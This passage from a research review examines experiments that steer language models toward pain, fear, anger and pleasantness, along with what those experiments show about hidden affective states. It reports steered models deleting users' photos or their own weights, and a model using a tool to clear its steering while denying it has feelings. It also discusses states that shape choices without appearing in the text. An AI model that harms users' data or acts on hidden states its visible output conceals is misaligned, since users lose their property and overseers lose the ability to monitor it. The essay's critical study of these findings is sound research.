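The steering also may not have induced the intended emotions. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, the researchers steered one layer at a time and asked the model to pick a label for its emotional state. At a strength of 1, anger steering made "anger" the most probable label at 20 of 88 layers, while fear steering made "fear" the most probable at none. Even at a strength of 80, fear steering did so at only 4 layers. The main experiment used strengths of 0.6 to 1.5, but it steered a third of the layers together, which has a larger effect than steering one.

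Steering changed the models' choices in the games, but unreliably. Some models barely responded, and others moved in the opposite direction from people. Ho and colleagues' written scenes had similarly inconsistent effects, so having a story in the prompt probably isn't the only cause of the inconsistency.

The researchers removed emotional wording from the options, so the models' choices contained none. In some runs the models also wrote out their reasoning, which could contain emotional wording.

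Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, studied reasoning, writing, safety and multi-step tasks. They steered Qwen3-8B at one layer along three scales from −10 to 10, for pleasantness, arousal and sense of control. They chose which features to steer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model the same task with different emotional labels, took the 50 features that changed most, and kept those that changed consistently.

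Keeping the task the same is an improvement on using emotional stories because it removes differences in topic. But a feature that responds to an emotional label might represent the request to act out that emotion. Steering with that feature could then amount to telling the model to do so, without putting the instruction in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues report that performance rose and fell along the scales, and that some emotional states improved both ability and safety. They measure the gains by comparing the best state with the neutral one, which favours emotion even if emotion has no effect. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70% in all 21 states, and it answers 200 questions in each. By chance alone, the best state would score about 76%, or somewhat less if the model tends to get the same questions right across states. A gain is therefore convincing only if it also appears on questions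 that were not used to choose the best state.

Removing emotional text from the prompt doesn't keep it out of the context, because a steered model may generate some itself and then process it as input. The correct answer to a reasoning question contains no emotional wording, but models often write a lot before reaching it, and steered models readily write emotional text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering strongly shifted the emotional tone of the output, and the three raters agreed closely about the shift. Steering toward anger made the model produce almost nothing but profanity.

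### The "pain" direction and the two buttons

One way to prevent emotional text is to let the model write almost nothing. Tagliabue and colleagues did this in the experiment that Lake (2026) covered for Fortune in *Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models*. Lake writes that emotion-like representations can shape models' behaviour "in ways their text output doesn't reveal".

Whether an induced state shows in the text depends on how much the model gets to write. Tagliabue and colleagues steered 25 models toward pain and had them continue unemotional texts, for example a sentence about putting receipts away followed by "I feel:". Every model wrote about distress. As the steering got stronger, their responses went from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and eventually to nonsense. The models almost never mentioned their bodies, even though some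 of the sentences used to derive the steering direction described physical injuries.

In the button experiment, by contrast, the model could reply only with the name of a button, such as "violet" or "guitar". The main results concern its first choice, made straight after the user's first message, so it had no distressed text of its own to continue. Tagliabue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models after fine-tuning them to stop denying that they have feelings. The table shows how often the 32B model chose the harmful button when neither button offered pain relief.

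| Harmful button | Alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | Does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos | Turns on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos | Deletes the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the model's own weights | Turns on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

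These shifts are very large, and they don't look like general confusion. On 100 factual questions, the steered model answered correctly in 138 of 200 attempts, compared with 137 without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues also tested 100 more random directions on these four comparisons, and at most 5 matched the pain direction on any one comparison.

But it's doubtful that the model was acting on anything like pain. People and animals in pain usually try to make it stop. When one button was supposed to bring relief with no penalty and the other did nothing, the 32B model chose relief in 56% of trials under pain steering and 86% without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pattern could resemble the passive despair of animals that can't escape pain. The steering direction might instead disrupt the model's usual avoidance of harm.

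A simpler possibility is that the direction represents the topic of harm and draws the model toward whichever option mentions it. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmful button worse. With steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, as we would expect if the direction drew it toward the topic. They don't interpret the choices as a preference for harm.

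The order in which the prompt described the buttons mattered too. Ferrara ran a version with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B in which the harmful button also promised relief. Under pain steering, the model deleted the user's photos in 92.1% of trials when that button came first and in 15.8% when it came second. Without steering, it never deleted them in either order.

The result is also little evidence of how a model behaves when a user mistreats it only in conversation. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed the model, and, without steering it, offered it the button that deletes the photos. The model chose that button in 0 of 560 first choices, even though such conversations activate the pain direction. When they steered the model at half the usual strength, most choices also stayed close to normal. A conversation may therefore induce a state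 far too weak to produce these choices, although Tagliabue and colleagues note that it might still affect milder ones.

### The same words with different activations

Berg and Kaiser came closest to showing that a state can affect choices without any emotional text. They ran their main experiments in two versions.

In the first version, a model wrote six short passages about each of two meaningless zones, with steering on for one zone and off for the other. Positive steering made the passages about that zone more pleasant, and the model later favoured it. When Berg and Kaiser had the model reprocess the same passages without steering, it still favoured that zone, though generally by less, so the emotional wording accounted for only part of the shift.

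In the second version, the model wrote all twelve passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished conversation through the model again, steered it only over the passages about one zone, and kept the resulting KV cache. They switched steering off before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text in its context was the same whether the steering had been positive, negative or absent. This resembles the cache experiment suggested earlier for a badgered model, with steering instead of rejections.

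The outcome was the choice margin

m = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each zone's name. If it gives 60% to one and 40% to the other, m is about 0.41. Berg and Kaiser subtracted the margin for the same conversation without steering, so a preference for a particular label or passage cancels out.

The margin rose steadily in OLMo-2-32B as steering went from negative to positive, and broadly did so in four other models. Two models showed no robust effect, including Gemma 3 27B, which expressed strong frustration in Soligo and colleagues' study. A model's choices therefore don't necessarily depend on a hidden state just because it displays a lot of emotion.

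The effect doesn't seem to be a bias toward a name or a topic. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question. The pain-steered model's answers to "better" and "worse" did not reverse this way. The effect also remained when the conversation contained only a zone's label and an empty reply, so it didn't need a passage for the steering to influence.

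Urgency is also an unlikely explanation. The pleasant passages covered both serenity and absorption in work, and the unpleasant ones covered both weariness and dread, so differences in energy should partly cancel. Berg and Kaiser also steered along three directions unrelated to emotion (indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow). These had smaller effects than the emotional direction in the five models that showed the main effect.

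The direction could still represent success and failure rather than pleasantness. One pleasant passage describes code that compiles on the first try, so a model might favour a zone because its activations represent things going well there. It isn't obvious how that differs from representing the zone as pleasant. Either way, this is good evidence that an affect-like state can change a choice when the visible text shows no sign of it.

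However, the experiment doesn't include an instruction to write neutrally or hide anything, and the unsteered passages were mildly positive on average. The experiment therefore supports the step in the masking argument where activations affect decisions directly, but doesn't test whether that effect would persist under such an instruction.

Berg and Kaiser also traced the effect through OLMo's training. The direction for pleasant and unpleasant states was almost the same in the base model as in the finished one, but it hardly affected the base model's choices. The effect emerged mainly during preference training. This late emergence is not clear evidence against imitation. The base model had already learned from human writing how people treat places they dread, but it hardly responded to the visible emotional wording either, so it may not have engaged with the question about zones.

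### Asking the model what it felt

If steering can change a model's choice without changing its text, the model might also be able to report the induced state. This is hard to test, because steering that is still on when the model is asked about the state affects its answer directly.

In Ferrara's results, with steering toward pain still on at the strongest setting, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and in 38.3% of answers about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Its apparent reports of pain were therefore no more reliable than its judgement of text that contained none. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in themselves in at most 1.9% of trials.

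Kalfus (2026) avoids this problem in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*. Kalfus gave two models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6, a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotion, and both agreed with it. In another version, Qwen wrote 1,200 answers with the argument in its context, and Kalfus then trained it on those answers without the argument. As a control, Kalfus trained a second copy of Qwen in the same way with an argument that it can't count letters.

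Kalfus then asked each model an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, and supplied a fixed answer. Kalfus steered the model toward an emotion only while it processed that answer, then switched the steering off and asked what it had felt. The supplied answer is the same with or without steering, so any difference between the reports must come from the activations.

If a persuaded model still reports the right emotion, it does so despite having been given a strong reason to deny it. If it reports nothing, the steering may have had no lasting effect, or the persuasion may have changed only the report. Kalfus says that the experiment is not evidence for or against consciousness, but that it perhaps shows internal effects of emotional introspection. Because the outcome is a self-report, it doesn't show whether the hidden emotion changed any decision. Adding a bet after the doorknob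 answer would make this a much better test of masking.

Any such report warrants caution. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews a year of experiments that inject a concept into a model and test whether the model detects it. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection.

The wording of a question can also change how a model reports its own state. *The Introspection Gap* (2026), a short informal note, reports that Qwen3-8B rated its anger at 0.0 even though steering toward anger had already changed its text. The rating rose when the question asked what a researcher would predict. The result is small, and a model could make that prediction from its own angry text, without access to any hidden state.

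Steered text often contains clues to the induced state. Ferrara gave answers written under strong pain steering to an unsteered copy of each model and asked it to describe their emotional tone. Depending on the model, the copy identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, and Qwen models often identified sadness instead. The steered models had mostly failed to name pain as their own state, so a model can fail to report a state that is detectable in its writing.

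A model may also act on a state while denying that it has any. Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo-2-32B and gave it a tool that would clear an unexplained "adjustment". It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. In one turn, it used the tool and also wrote "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences". But the steered model was also writing about how things were going, and something in that text might have led it to use the tool. This result is therefore weaker evidence for a hidden state than the choice of zones.

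### What an emotion would have to reorganise

Goldenberg and Gross would probably not call any of these states an emotion. Their June 2026 critique of Anthropic's work on Claude sets a demanding standard for steering experiments.

Appraisal theories require an emotion to involve an interpretation of the situation and to reorganise how the system works. Differences in interpretation explain why the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Steering induces a state without this interpretation, since nothing has happened to the model that would make fear appropriate. A steering experiment can therefore test only the second requirement.

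In people, that reorganisation does more than narrow attention and speed up decisions. Fear also makes emotional material easier to remember, anger makes people more willing to confront someone, and guilt makes them want to repair the damage. These changes fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the Anthropic study mainly measured Claude's outputs, including its preferences and misbehaviour, and not how emotion changed the processing behind them.

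Later steering studies meet parts of this standard. Berg and Kaiser's effect continues after the steering stops, and OLMo's use of the tool to clear negative steering looks something like a motive to escape. The evidence on memory is weaker. Steering changed which zone a model chose, but most models could still repeat the first passage about a zone word for word about as accurately as before. This suggests that steering attached a value to the zone more than it changed how the model processes text in general, although a word-for-word recall test wouldn't show whether emotional details had become more prominent.

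The evidence that pain steering leads to hurried, low-effort decisions is also weak. Pain steering raised the rate at which Tagliabue and colleagues' model chose a quick, low-effort answer from 3% to 15%, but fear steering raised it to 14% and random directions raised it to 10%. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from the disturbance from steering itself.

Attention would be a better thing to measure, because researchers can see how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. They could steer a model toward fear during an unrelated passage, switch the steering off, and then give it a long report containing one threatening sentence. If steering made the model give the threat more weight and the other details less, and changed its decision as a result, that would be close to the narrowing Goldenberg and Gross describe. The text would be identical in every condition, so emotional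 wording couldn't explain the difference. Researchers would still need to compare fear with a steering direction for urgency, since a model that represents time as short might narrow its attention in the same way.
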